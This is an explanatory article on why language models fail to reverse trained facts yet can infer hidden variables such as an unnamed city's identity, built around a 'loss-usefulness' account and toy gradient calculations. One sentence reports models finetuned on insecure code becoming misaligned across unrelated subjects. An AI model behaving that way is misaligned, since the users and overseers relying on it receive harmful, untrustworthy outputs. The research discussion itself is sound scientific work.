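# Does usefulness for the training loss explain why language models fail to reverse facts yet infer hidden variables?

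## What are the two findings, and why look for one explanation?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting the next word. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well these models can use facts from their training that the question doesn't repeat. Two of the results are hard to reconcile. After training on "A is B", a model usually cannot answer "A" when asked who or what B is. Yet after training on thousands of scattered observations, a model can sometimes infer and state the hidden quantity behind them, even though none of the observations mentions it. One proposed explanation for both results is that training teaches a model only what helps it predict each word of its training text from the words before it.

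### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls models that work strictly from left to right autoregressive; GPT, Claude and Llama are all autoregressive. Training a model to predict the next token can teach it arithmetic and facts, because knowing some arithmetic helps it complete "The square root of 4 is" and knowing a fact about Virginia Woolf helps it complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is".

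Language models are usually trained to reduce the next-token loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each token. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −log p. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. In the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", the loss at "Chancellor" depends on the probability the model gave that word after "Olaf Scholz was the ninth". The loss at "Scholz" depends on the probability of that name after "Olaf" and any earlier text. Each word is predicted only from the words to its left, so the loss on this sentence doesn't measure how well the model predicts "Scholz" from "Chancellor".

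The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss on the current batch of text would change if the weight moved slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient. A gradient step shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weight equals the old one minus η times its rate, where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. Gradient descent repeats such steps, batch after batch. Each step is based on the current batch's loss, so if a change to the weights would help answer a question a user asks next year but doesn't improve the current predictions, the gradient doesn't push the weights towards it. The change may still happen as a side effect, because all predictions share the same weights and a change that improves one can also improve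 another.

Developers first take these steps over a vast body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Finetuning continues the process on a smaller set of texts with a narrower purpose, such as sample conversations that show a model how to follow instructions. When the texts are conversations, the developer may compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model sees the user's messages as context but isn't trained to predict them. Finetuning suits experiments on learning because researchers can make up facts that the model has never seen and control how each one is worded.

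A fact can also reach a model through the prompt, the text a user gives it to answer or continue. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, and not the weights. They call improvement of this sort, which involves no gradient step, in-context learning. A fact in the prompt stays available word for word while the model computes its reply, whereas a fact from training leaves only a change to the weights, and whether the model recalls the fact when asked depends on what that change was.

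Both findings concern out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer, uses the term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, and none of that reasoning appears in the context. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it answers "Camilo José Cela" at once, without first writing down 1989, it has presumably combined two facts inside the network. In the experiments behind the two findings, the facts also appear only in training, so the prompt contains neither the premises nor the steps.

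### A conclusion that models miss and one that they reach

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned models on short statements with a fixed word order and then asked about them from the other end. The example in the abstract of *The Reversal Curse* is the sentence about Olaf Scholz. A model that has learned it may well answer "Who was Olaf Scholz?" and still fail on "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" In the trained sentence Scholz is the source, and the office, which the model learns to predict from him, is the target. A reversal question supplies the target and asks for the source. The model does not merely prefer some other answer by a small margin: the right name gets no more probability than a name picked at random. (The finetuning experiments used invented people. A real chancellor probably turns up in pretraining text in both orders, which would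 hide the effect.)

Two other groups found the same failure at about the same time, one by training models from scratch and the other by estimating how much individual training examples influence a model's output. The difficulty has persisted in models developed since 2023. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering still struggle with direct reversals of facts from their training.

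Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that models can infer a fact their training data never states. The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on statements about a place called "City 50337". Each statement gave the place's distance from a known city, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. The full task description also mentions compass directions. No statement said that the place was Paris or in France. Afterwards the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could pick out a typical food there, without seeing the statements in the prompt or writing out any reasoning.

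The city's identity is a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that explains many training examples but is not stated in any of them. In the same study, models recovered the bias of a coin after training on single flips, and the definition of a function after training on input-output pairs. Treutlein and colleagues call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning; a shorter name is latent inference. It is far from reliable. The models failed on some functions, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the stronger GPT-4.

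### Why the pair is puzzling

Reversing the Scholz sentence takes one step, and Berglund and colleagues remark that this generalization seems trivial for a person. They acknowledge that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models. Identifying City 50337 as Paris takes much more inference. One distance narrows the location to a circle on the globe, and each further distance rules out more of that circle. The distances were noisy, the known cities were all far away, and the model had to rely on its own knowledge of where those cities are. A person with a globe and a ruler could find the city from a handful of distances, whereas the model trained on about five thousand examples for each hidden city, mixed with examples about other hidden cities. If the difficulty of the inference determined which task a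 model could do, we would expect it to reverse the Scholz sentence and fail to identify Paris.

Putting the facts into the prompt makes this stranger, because reversal becomes easy and identifying the hidden city becomes hard. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested a Gemini model on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. The model answered nearly every reversed question when the whole set was in the prompt, but almost none after plain finetuning on the same set. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it reason in writing, it essentially failed to identify the city, though finetuned copies of the same model succeeded.

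That second comparison is rough because two hundred examples are far fewer than five thousand, nobody tuned the prompts, and GPT-4 did better in early trials. Even so, the two comparisons together make it hard to explain the reversal failure by a general weakness in logic, or the discovery of Paris by a general strength in reasoning. The place to look for an explanation is how gradient steps change the weights when a model trains on a fact in a given form.

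There is also a historical reason to treat the results together. Two of the researchers on *The Reversal Curse* came across the reversal failure while working on an earlier paper about out-of-context reasoning, and Evans is an author of both *The Reversal Curse* and the study by Treutlein and colleagues. His primer classes both results as out-of-context reasoning. It uses the work of Treutlein and colleagues as one of its two main examples, and lists *The Reversal Curse* among the founding papers as the one that introduced "a fundamental limitation" of this ability in autoregressive models. The primer does not try to explain why models succeed in one case and fail in the other, although Evans does suggest that in the inductive cases some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the network learns a way to compress its data.

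### The loss-usefulness account

According to the loss-usefulness account, both results arise because gradient descent builds an internal representation (a pattern in the network that stands for something, such as a place or an office) only when it lowers the loss on the tokens being trained, in the trained direction (the order in which the parts of a fact appear). In the Scholz sentence, a link from the man's name to the office makes "ninth Chancellor" easier to predict, so training builds that link, but it doesn't build the reverse link because that would make no word in the sentence easier to predict. With City 50337, placing the unknown city on the map that the network has from pretraining makes its distances to Sydney and all the other known cities easier to predict. Training therefore builds a representation of the city's location, since that one location helps with thousands of predictions.

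The account grew out of separate remarks about each result. Berglund and colleagues briefly suggested that models fail to reverse facts because the gradient update is "myopic", meaning that it depends on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. For latent inference, a reader replying to Treutlein and colleagues' online summary proposed that the network already has the relevant concept before finetuning, and that each of the many gradient steps slightly strengthens the connection from the unfamiliar name to that concept.

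No training example rewarded the words "City 50337 is Paris" either, since the loss covered only distances and directions. If the Scholz answer is missing because nothing in training required it, the same reasoning seems to rule out the answer "Paris". The account has to answer this objection by appealing to pretraining. The claim would be that once finetuning connects "City 50337" to the model's existing representation of Paris, the model can already get from there to the city's name, country and food, so finetuning doesn't have to teach those links. Experiments can test this claim, but it makes the account more complicated than its one-line version, because what a model learns now depends on what it could do before. The word "only" can also be read less strictly, to mean just that training favors the smallest change that lowers the loss.

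If some version of the loss-usefulness account holds, someone who knows the training data and which tokens count towards the loss can predict part of what a model will learn before anyone trains it. For example, a firm that finetunes a model on product names followed by part numbers should not expect it to find a product from its part number, and should add examples in the other order. Such predictions also matter for safety. Treutlein and colleagues began from the worry that a developer might delete every sentence that states some hazardous fact, such as a step in making a pathogen, while hints of it remain scattered through the rest of the data. On the loss-usefulness account, deletion may not be enough if knowing the fact would still make the remaining sentences easier to predict.

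Finetuning has produced larger surprises than these, which is part of the appeal of any method for predicting them. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several. Models finetuned on insecure code can report that their code is insecure, and may become misaligned across many unrelated subjects. A model finetuned to give nineteenth-century bird names starts to behave in general as though it were living then. The loss makes this easy to explain afterwards, because a network that leans towards nineteenth-century text of every kind will give the old names a higher probability. Forecasting it is harder, because a network that learned only the old names would predict them just as well, and someone would have had to say beforehand which of the two training would produce.

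## What exactly does the account claim?

The idea that training builds only what lowers the loss on trained tokens can mean several things, and different evidence would count against each. We can distinguish these meanings by writing down the loss on a single fact and working out how one gradient step changes the weights.

### The loss on a single fact

Take a document of the form "A is B", where A is a name and B is a description. A model that works from left to right predicts A with nothing before it, and then predicts B after reading A. Its loss on the document is

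−log p(A) − log p(B | A)

where p(B | A) means the probability that the model gives to B after A. (The word "is" adds another term, but one that hardly varies from fact to fact.) A reversal question depends on p(A | B), the probability of the name after the description, and that quantity appears nowhere in the loss. Both terms can fall close to their minimum whatever value p(A | B) has.

The term −log p(A) trains the model to produce the name, but only at the start of a document. It makes every name in the training set more likely as an opening, which doesn't help the model choose between those names when a prompt gives the description.

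*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) makes the point more generally. The rules of probability let us split the probability of a text into a chain of predictions that takes the tokens in any order. The true probabilities give the same product in every order, so p(A) × p(B | A) must equal p(B) × p(A | B). A network's estimates don't have to satisfy that equation, because the network computes p(B | A) from one input and p(A | B) from another, and left-to-right training never compares the two. The paper's example is a database of soccer players in which each name comes before the player's attributes. A model might memorise the database and still invent names when a user asks for players of a certain nationality who play in a certain position.

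Others have described the same gap. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) proposed that training on text where one entity always comes before another raises the probability of the later entity given the earlier one, but gives "no assurance" about the reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls the training signal of left-to-right models "intrinsically directional".

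In one sense, the weights still contain the reversed answer. Since p(A | B) is proportional to p(A) × p(B | A), and training improves both of these quantities, someone could compute the answer from them. Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on thirty invented people whose names came before their descriptions. A user could find who matches a description by giving the model each name in turn and choosing the one that makes the description most probable. That takes thirty runs of the network, whereas a model answering a reversal question has to produce the name in one go.

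The relation between A and B also matters. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) represents a fact as a source, a relation and a target, and keeps those labels fixed whichever way a question is asked. If the trained fact is "Tom is the parent of John", Tom is the source even in the question "Whose child is John?" In this notation, the missing quantity is p(source | relation, target).

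### Separate weights and tied weights

The loss formula shows which predictions training improves directly. Whether other predictions improve too depends on how the network stores what it learns. We can see this in a toy model that is just a table of weights, with a row for each input word and a column for each possible next word. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts its formal theory of weight asymmetry from a model that reduces to such a table in its simplest case.

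Suppose the vocabulary has four words: Scholz, Macron, chancellor and president. To get the probabilities of the next word, the model takes the row for the current word, raises e to the power of each weight, and divides each result by their sum. At first every weight is 0, so every word has a probability of 0.25 after any other. Then the model trains on the two-word document "Scholz chancellor". (We can leave out the prediction of the opening word, which has a row of its own.)

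The gradient is p − 1, or −0.75, for the correct column and p, or 0.25, for each of the other three columns in the Scholz row. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the Scholz-to-chancellor weight to 0.75 and lowers the other three weights to −0.25. This raises the probability of "chancellor" after "Scholz" from 0.25 to 0.48, and a second step on the same document raises it to 0.65.

The weight from chancellor to Scholz is in another row, so the loss on this document doesn't depend on it and its gradient is zero. However many times the model trains on "Scholz chancellor", the probability of "Scholz" after "chancellor" stays at 0.25, the same as random guessing among four words.

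Suppose instead that the table holds a single number for each pair of words, which the model uses in both directions. The document and the loss are unchanged, so p(Scholz | chancellor) is still absent from the loss. But the step that raises the weight from Scholz to chancellor now also raises the weight from chancellor to Scholz, because they are the same number.

| After one step on "Scholz chancellor" | Separate weights | Tied weights |
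|---|---|---|
| Weight from Scholz to chancellor | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weight from chancellor to Scholz | 0 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "chancellor" after "Scholz" | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Probability of "Scholz" after "chancellor" | 0.25 | 0.41 |

With tied weights, a model that learns a fact also learns its reverse. So the loss formula implies the reversal curse only when combined with a second premise, namely that the weights mapping a name to its description are mostly different from those mapping the description back to the name.

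That premise is plausible for real networks, but it is a fact about how they are built, not about the loss. A commenter on Berglund, Tong and colleagues' forum post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* argued that the network learns something like a lookup table from input A to output B, which is a different mechanism from a lookup from B to A. Zhu and colleagues expect the two directions to be somewhat related in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, because its weights combine in several ways. They find that the relation is weak.

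Zhu and colleagues think it would be impractical for developers to tie the weights, because it would require finding the right constraint inside a large network for even one pair of relations, and language has a great many. Tying the weights for every relation would also teach the model falsehoods, since, as Kitouni and colleagues point out, "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice.

### What a hidden variable saves

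The same arithmetic can show why a model would learn something that no document states. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and each training document reports one flip. Without information about the coin, a model's best prediction is 0.5 for each side, for a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), on every flip. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357 when the coin lands heads and 1.204 when it lands tails, for an average of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.611. Learning the bias therefore lowers the loss by an average of 0.082 nats per flip, including on new flips.

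Memorising old flips doesn't reduce the training loss. The flips are independent, so past outcomes help predict the next one only by improving the estimate of the coin's bias. In the coin experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, the documents didn't number the flips either. The same short piece of code appeared repeatedly, sometimes with heads as the answer and sometimes with tails, so a model couldn't link an outcome to a particular flip.

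Even here, a model could learn something other than the bias of each coin. The researchers presented each of four coins in fifteen ways. For example, one program printed the result of the flip, and another printed whether a bet on it had succeeded. A network could predict the training documents just as well by storing a separate rate for each presentation of each coin, or sixty numbers instead of four. It would have had a hundred documents from which to learn each number.

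A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 on the 0.7 coin has a loss of 0.639, so it already gets about two-thirds of the possible reduction in loss. Training should therefore teach the direction of a bias more readily than its size. The size is also hard to infer from the data. Treutlein and colleagues calculate in *Connecting the Dots* that even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin with 90% accuracy.

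The models' learned probabilities don't fit this arithmetic well. They were too high, averaging about 0.82 heads for a 0.7 coin and about 0.97 for a 0.8 coin. Predicting 0.97 for the 0.8 coin gives an expected loss of 0.726 nats a flip, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Plain gradient descent on this loss would have pushed the probability back down. Treutlein and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect either the models' earlier training on human feedback or an undisclosed step in OpenAI's finetuning service. If it was the finetuning step, the service didn't minimise quite the same loss as the one in this calculation.

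### When a lookup table would do as well

Functions are a harder case for the account. In the same study, the models trained on pairs such as 19 and 33 for the function x+14, which appeared only under a meaningless name. The inputs were the 198 integers from −99 to 98, and each appeared about thirteen times per function. A model that memorised the 198 answers would predict the training documents as well as one that had learned to add 14, except when an input came up for the first time, which is roughly one document in thirteen.

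So the saving in loss hardly distinguishes the rule from the table. To explain why a model learns the rule, the account must also claim that the rule is the smaller change to the network. Pretraining has already taught the network to add, and connecting a new name to "add 14" may take less change than storing 198 separate answers. The models could even define functions with constants such as 883. Pretraining is unlikely to have produced a concept of "adding 883", so the network would have to use its existing ability to add and learn the number.

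Some functions in the study make better tests than others. For eight of the nineteen functions in the main experiment, including x+14, the researchers also trained the models on combinations with other functions, for which a table of 198 answers would not have been enough. The same is true of x+883, which belonged to a separate experiment on large constants. The function x−1 is a cleaner test because the models saw only its inputs and outputs. They gave a correct definition about 65% of the time. An input outside the trained range, such as 500, can directly test whether a model has learned the rule or memorized a table, because the table would have no entry for it.

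### Three versions of the claim

The coin, the function and the two toy tables depend on different claims about training, and people who offer the account don't always distinguish these claims.

The necessity claim is that a representation forms only if it lowers the loss on a trained target. If the weights are separate, the reversal curse follows directly from this claim. The claim would be false if a model learned something that didn't help it predict any trained token. The tied table is a counterexample on paper, and a real model may be another. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports finetuning a one-billion-parameter model on facts stated in one direction, along with statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Those statements contain no information about who is married to whom, yet the model answered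 about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when it was trained on the facts alone.

A defender could reply that the reverse ability was a by-product of a shared weight that did lower the loss, and this may well be true. But if any unexpected ability can count as a by-product of a useful one, the necessity claim rules nothing out. It makes a prediction only if its defender says beforehand which abilities share weights.

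The sufficiency claim is that a representation forms whenever it would lower the loss on a trained target. The account needs something like this claim to explain latent inference, because the fact that knowing a coin's bias would lower the loss explains why a model learns the bias only if such reductions tend to produce learning. Without further limits the claim is obviously false, since no language model has learned everything that would help it predict its training text. To test it, we have to fix the amount of data and the size of the reduction in loss, then look for a latent that the model still fails to learn. The hidden-city experiment in *Connecting the Dots* may be such a case. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. The correct location would have predicted those distances better.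 Treutlein and colleagues attribute the error to the model's strong expectation, from pretraining, that a city will be a famous one.

The efficiency claim is that, among solutions with similar loss, training finds the one that needs the smallest change to the weights. The account needs this claim to explain x+14 and the choice between four coin biases and sixty separate rates. The claim also fits the reversal results better than the necessity claim does. If the reverse link needs weights of its own, adding it is an extra change with no benefit, so training leaves it out. If other training data make including the link a smaller change than avoiding it, the link appears. Ma and colleagues prove a result of roughly this kind for a very small transformer, though their theorem concerns the overall size of the weights, not their distance from a pretrained starting point.

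Refuting the efficiency claim would require showing that training produced the larger of two changes that fit equally well. The size of each change has to be measured independently, because it would be circular to call the rule a smaller change than the table on the grounds that the model learned the rule. One could finetune one copy of a model on x+14 and another on 198 arbitrary pairs of numbers, then compare how far the weights moved. If the first copy moved as far as the second, the preference for rules would need another explanation.

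### What one gradient step takes into account

All three claims concern the model's loss on the current batch of documents. Berglund and colleagues called the gradient update myopic because it depends only on this loss. They observe that a rational learner training on "A is B" would also change its representation of B to include A. That change would help if the next batch contained "B is A", but it does not reduce the loss on the current batch.

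People vary the order in which they state facts, so a corpus that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A" as well. A network in which training on one order also improved predictions of the other would therefore have a lower total loss over pretraining. But this advantage appears only after the weights have changed, and the ordinary gradient measures how a change to the weights affects current predictions, not how it affects what later updates will do. So gradient descent doesn't directly favor such a network, although it might produce one incidentally. Berglund and colleagues note that their argument doesn't rule out a network that has come to store facts symmetrically.

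Within a single document, however, the loss can include predicting a name after its description. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a text that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman to travel to space, then begins the next sentence with "As the first woman in space" before repeating her name. Because the name also appears a few words earlier, the model can predict it well by looking back at the text. Documents like this one train a model to reverse facts in its context, but do little to train it to store the reverse link in its weights. That would explain why the same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

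Latent inference, by contrast, requires no foresight. If a model gives heads 0.5 on the 0.7 coin, each heads pushes the underlying weight up by 0.5 (times the learning rate) and each tails pushes it down by 0.5, so the average push is 0.2 upward. This average shrinks as the probability rises and reaches zero at 0.7. Each step uses only its own flips, but together the steps reach the bias because every document about the coin requires the same prediction, whereas a reversed document would require a different one.

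### Learning a latent and stating it

The account so far doesn't imply that the model can describe what it has learned. To predict flips, the model needs something that works like a bias of 0.7, but it doesn't need to connect this to the words "lands heads 70% of the time". If it can answer a question about the bias, that connection must come from elsewhere, presumably from pretraining, as with the name of the hidden city.

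*Connecting the Dots* suggests that a model can learn about a function without being able to define it. When asked for a definition of x+5, the models never gave the right one, but they often replied with x+1, x+2 or x+3. They seem to have learned that the function adds a small number, and they may have learned which number even though they couldn't state it. Treutlein and colleagues can't explain why x+5 should be so much harder than x−1, and they warn that results for single functions are noisy.

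With the coins, every model preferred the answer 0.8 when it had to choose between 0.7 and 0.8. But the preference was stronger in models that had trained on a 0.8 coin, and the researchers could use its strength to tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases. The models had therefore learned something about the bias that their direct answers didn't show. GPT-4 predicted the flips no better than GPT-3.5 did, but it was much better at saying whether a coin was biased or fair. That difference can't come from how useful the latent was for the training loss. A test of whether a latent formed should therefore include questions whose answers depend on it, such as which way to bet, as well as requests to name it.

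### Four predictions

With these qualifications, the account makes four predictions that experiments can check.

1. A model fails at reversal when training never requires it to predict the source from the target. This follows from the necessity claim, provided that the two directions use mostly separate weights. Merely having the source among the predicted tokens shouldn't help if the model can copy it from the context or needs only to open a document with it.

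2. Training the model to predict the source from the target repairs the failure. This relies on the sufficiency claim, and it is the less secure half of the pair. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that making the source a prediction target is necessary for reversal but not always enough.

3. A model learns a latent variable when many trained targets depend on it. The larger the saving on each target, and the more targets share the variable, the more reliably the model should learn it. Where memorising would lower the loss equally well, the prediction holds only if the efficiency claim does too.

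4. A model doesn't learn a representation that helps with no trained target, even if the training text contains all the evidence for it. Suppose that every document about the 0.7 coin gave the result of the flip before asking for it. The model could copy the answer, the bias would save nothing, and the model should be unable to tell which way the coin leans, although it had read exactly the same flips.

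## Does the account explain why reversed facts are not learned?

The first prediction of the loss-usefulness account is that a model fails to reverse a fact when training never requires it to predict the source from the target. The main tests use invented facts so that researchers know the order in which the model has seen each source and target.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the facts at random into three sets of thirty. The name always came before the description in the first set and after it in the second. The third set gave each fact in both orders, but in separate documents. Each fact appeared in thirty wordings for each order used, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help a model generalize. That made 3,600 short documents, each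 about one person.

They finetuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and then tested them with ten new wordings in each direction. The largest model gave these results:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the trained order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to exact-match scoring, since a name is easier to reproduce exactly than a whole description.

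The third set was meant to teach the models that a fact stated in one order is often stated in the other. A model that had learned this pattern could have applied it to the other sixty people, but none did. The account would lead us to expect this. A model could lower its loss on the third set by learning two separate links for each person, one from name to description and one from description to name. A general habit of reversing facts would not have made any document about the other sixty people easier to predict, because the documents about each of them used only one order.

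The researchers tried to remove the failure by running the smallest GPT-3 with twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size, repeating the test on Llama-7b (an open model from Meta), and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents. With the larger dataset, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. In that run and in the twenty trials, the loss covered every token, including the names, so the source was among the predicted tokens in the name-first documents. But it came at or near the start, before the description, and including it in the loss there didn't help. This fits the qualification attached to the first prediction.

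A further experiment used instructions instead of facts. One version of the training data for Llama models contained instructions to answer a certain question with a certain answer. The other contained instructions with the same meaning, but with the answer stated before the question. Both versions included a thousand worked examples, each a question followed by the right answer. On held-out questions, the models scored above 80% when the instruction had put the question first and below 7% when it had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few successes in the second case to chance, since a model can sometimes give the right answer by reusing a trained answer on a related subject.

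### Whether the model learned anything in reverse

Accuracy could miss partial learning, because a model would still answer wrongly if finetuning made the right name a hundred times more probable but left it improbable. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the log-probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. Both were typically around −10.5, or about one chance in 36,000. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve finetuning runs, three at each of four model sizes.

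In eleven of the twelve runs, the right name had a slightly lower average than the wrong one. All the runs used the same thirty facts, so this is much weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be, but it doesn't suggest a small benefit that the tests were too weak to detect. A small penalty could arise because the wrong names came from the finetuning set. If some of them belonged to people whose descriptions came first, training had taught the model to produce those names after a description.

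The near-zero score that Lampinen and colleagues got after finetuning Gemini on the same celebrities shows a stronger effect of this kind. They scored the right name against three wrong ones, so guessing would give 25%, which is about what the model scored before finetuning. Afterwards it favored the names it had learned to produce as targets, whatever the description. If it had learned nothing about the reverse direction, it would have stayed at 25%. In the loss formula, each step that raises a name's probability after one description can also raise it after other descriptions, because the prompts are similar and share weights. Names that appeared only as sources don't get this increase.

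### Real people and real books

The best-known results in *The Reversal Curse* concern real celebrities and are harder to interpret. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When they then asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity in 33% of cases, even though they counted an answer as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

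The two percentages have different bases, because the second covers only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. Its score for naming the parent on those pairs is therefore 100% by construction. Such filtering favors whichever direction the researchers filter by. Berglund and colleagues also point out that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which would make it less likely to answer questions about celebrities' parents. To check this, they tested Llama-1 models without such training, which were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

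The hypothesis is that the pretraining text contains few sentences in which the parent comes first, but Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's data. A parent's name is also much rarer than a celebrity's, and a model might do worse when the question contains a rare name, regardless of the order in training. The researchers call their conclusions from this test tentative, and the test adds little to the evidence from invented people.

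A test with novels avoids some of these problems. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a sentence from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for either the next sentence or the previous one. Its accuracy was 65.9% for the next sentence and 0.8% for the previous one. A difference in rarity can't explain the gap, because every copy of the novel has its sentences in the same order and the same sentences serve as questions and as answers. However, the forward question closely resembles the training text, where one sentence directly follows another. The test therefore compares reciting forwards with reciting backwards, and people also find reciting backwards hard.

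GPT-4 did better at giving the preceding verse in the Bible, where it wrote down the number of the given verse, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the many copies of the Bible online in which verse numbers appear both before and after the text. Each step then follows an order that the model has seen.

All these scores come from 2023 models and are out of date. Allen-Zhu and Li still found failures of this kind in GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* suggests that the difficulty persists in 2026, but it doesn't show how a current commercial model would score on the celebrity questions.

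### Training a model from scratch

In finetuning experiments, models may fail to reverse facts because pretraining had already made them resistant to reversal, or because a few thousand documents are too few to teach it. Allen-Zhu and Li ruled out both possibilities by training small transformers from random weights. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city where the employer is based. Each person's biography stated these facts in six sentences and always began with the person's name.

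The reversed questions asked for a name given some of the attributes. The easiest gave all of the attributes and asked only for the first name. The researchers trained the models on reversed questions and answers for half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models therefore had 50,000 people to learn reversal from, compared with thirty in Berglund and colleagues' third set. The researchers either mixed the questions into the main training or finetuned on them afterwards, and accuracy on the test half was close to zero both ways. The result didn't change when they used up to five million people, larger models and the Llama and Mistral designs.

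In one version of the biographies, every sentence began with the person's full name, and the sentences came in random order. From the second sentence on, the model had to predict the name after reading some of the attributes, which is the direction a reversal question needs. But the name had already appeared at the start of the first sentence, so the model could copy it, and linking the attributes to the name didn't help. Models trained on these biographies failed at reversal like the others. Accuracy improved only when some attributes came before the first appearance of the name.

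Another result in the same paper separates usefulness from word order. In these biographies the employer determines the employer's city, and in some versions the person's name always came first, then the employer, then the city. The model did not learn to go from the person to the city, as it should have if word order alone decided what a model learns. By the time it had to predict the city, it had already read the employer's name, which was enough to determine the city, so a direct link from person to city would have barely reduced the loss.

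Models trained on these biographies could name a person's employer and then its city almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell drastically when they had to give the city first. Models trained on biographies with shuffled sentences did almost perfectly in both orders, because the city sometimes came before the employer and the model then had to predict the city from the person. In this case the right word order was not enough, and the missing ability would have had little effect on the loss.

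Allen-Zhu and Li instead read this result as early evidence that models need to write out intermediate facts before using them. The two readings are compatible, since a model that has learned only the route through the employer has to write down the employer first. Allen-Zhu and Li don't say that the accuracy fell to zero, so some direct link may have formed.

### Measuring the effect of a flipped sentence

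The loss explains the reversal curse only if the two directions use mostly separate weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) comes close to measuring whether they do in large pretrained models. An influence function estimates how much the probability of a particular answer would change if one training document counted slightly more in the training loss. It compares the gradient from the document with the gradient from the answer, after correcting for the curvature of the loss. If a fact and its reverse depended on the same weights, a document that stated the fact in one order would have a large influence on the answer in the other order.

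The researchers first noticed the effect in real training text. The documents with the most influence on the answer "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was" consistently mentioned the office before the name. The researchers then wrote artificial documents about invented things, including a first President of the Republic of Astrobia named Zorald Pfaff. Documents that put the office before the name strongly influenced the answer "Zorald Pfaff", even with different wording, while those that put the name first had much less influence.

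When the researchers deleted the office from the name-first sentence, its remaining influence stayed the same. So the sentence was making the words "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general without connecting them to the office, much as minimizing the term −log p(A) in the loss formula makes a name more likely regardless of the description. The researchers got the same pattern with an invented substance called gleem.

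The effect also appeared in translation. For an answer that translated English into Mandarin, Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin before the English in a training document cut the document's influence by at least a factor of ten. The example they print in full shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, but 0.030 is still close to the 0.020 for a document containing only the Mandarin.

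They also propose a reason why the weights would be separate. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, with the preceding words entering at the bottom and the prediction of the next word forming near the top. In "George Washington was the first President", the lower layers have to represent Washington and the upper layers have to produce the office. For the reversed question, the lower layers have to represent the office and the upper layers have to produce Washington. Since each layer has its own weights, a change that helps with one task need not help with the other. Berglund and colleagues cite related evidence from model editing, where researchers change a fact by altering weights directly. An edit made in one direction doesn't carry over to the other.

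Influence functions describe only small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues warn that models might still learn to generalize across word orders through processes that the method misses. The finetuning experiments cover part of this gap because they train the models instead of estimating the effect of training. But influence functions can be applied to ordinary pretraining, which Berglund and colleagues could not afford to repeat.

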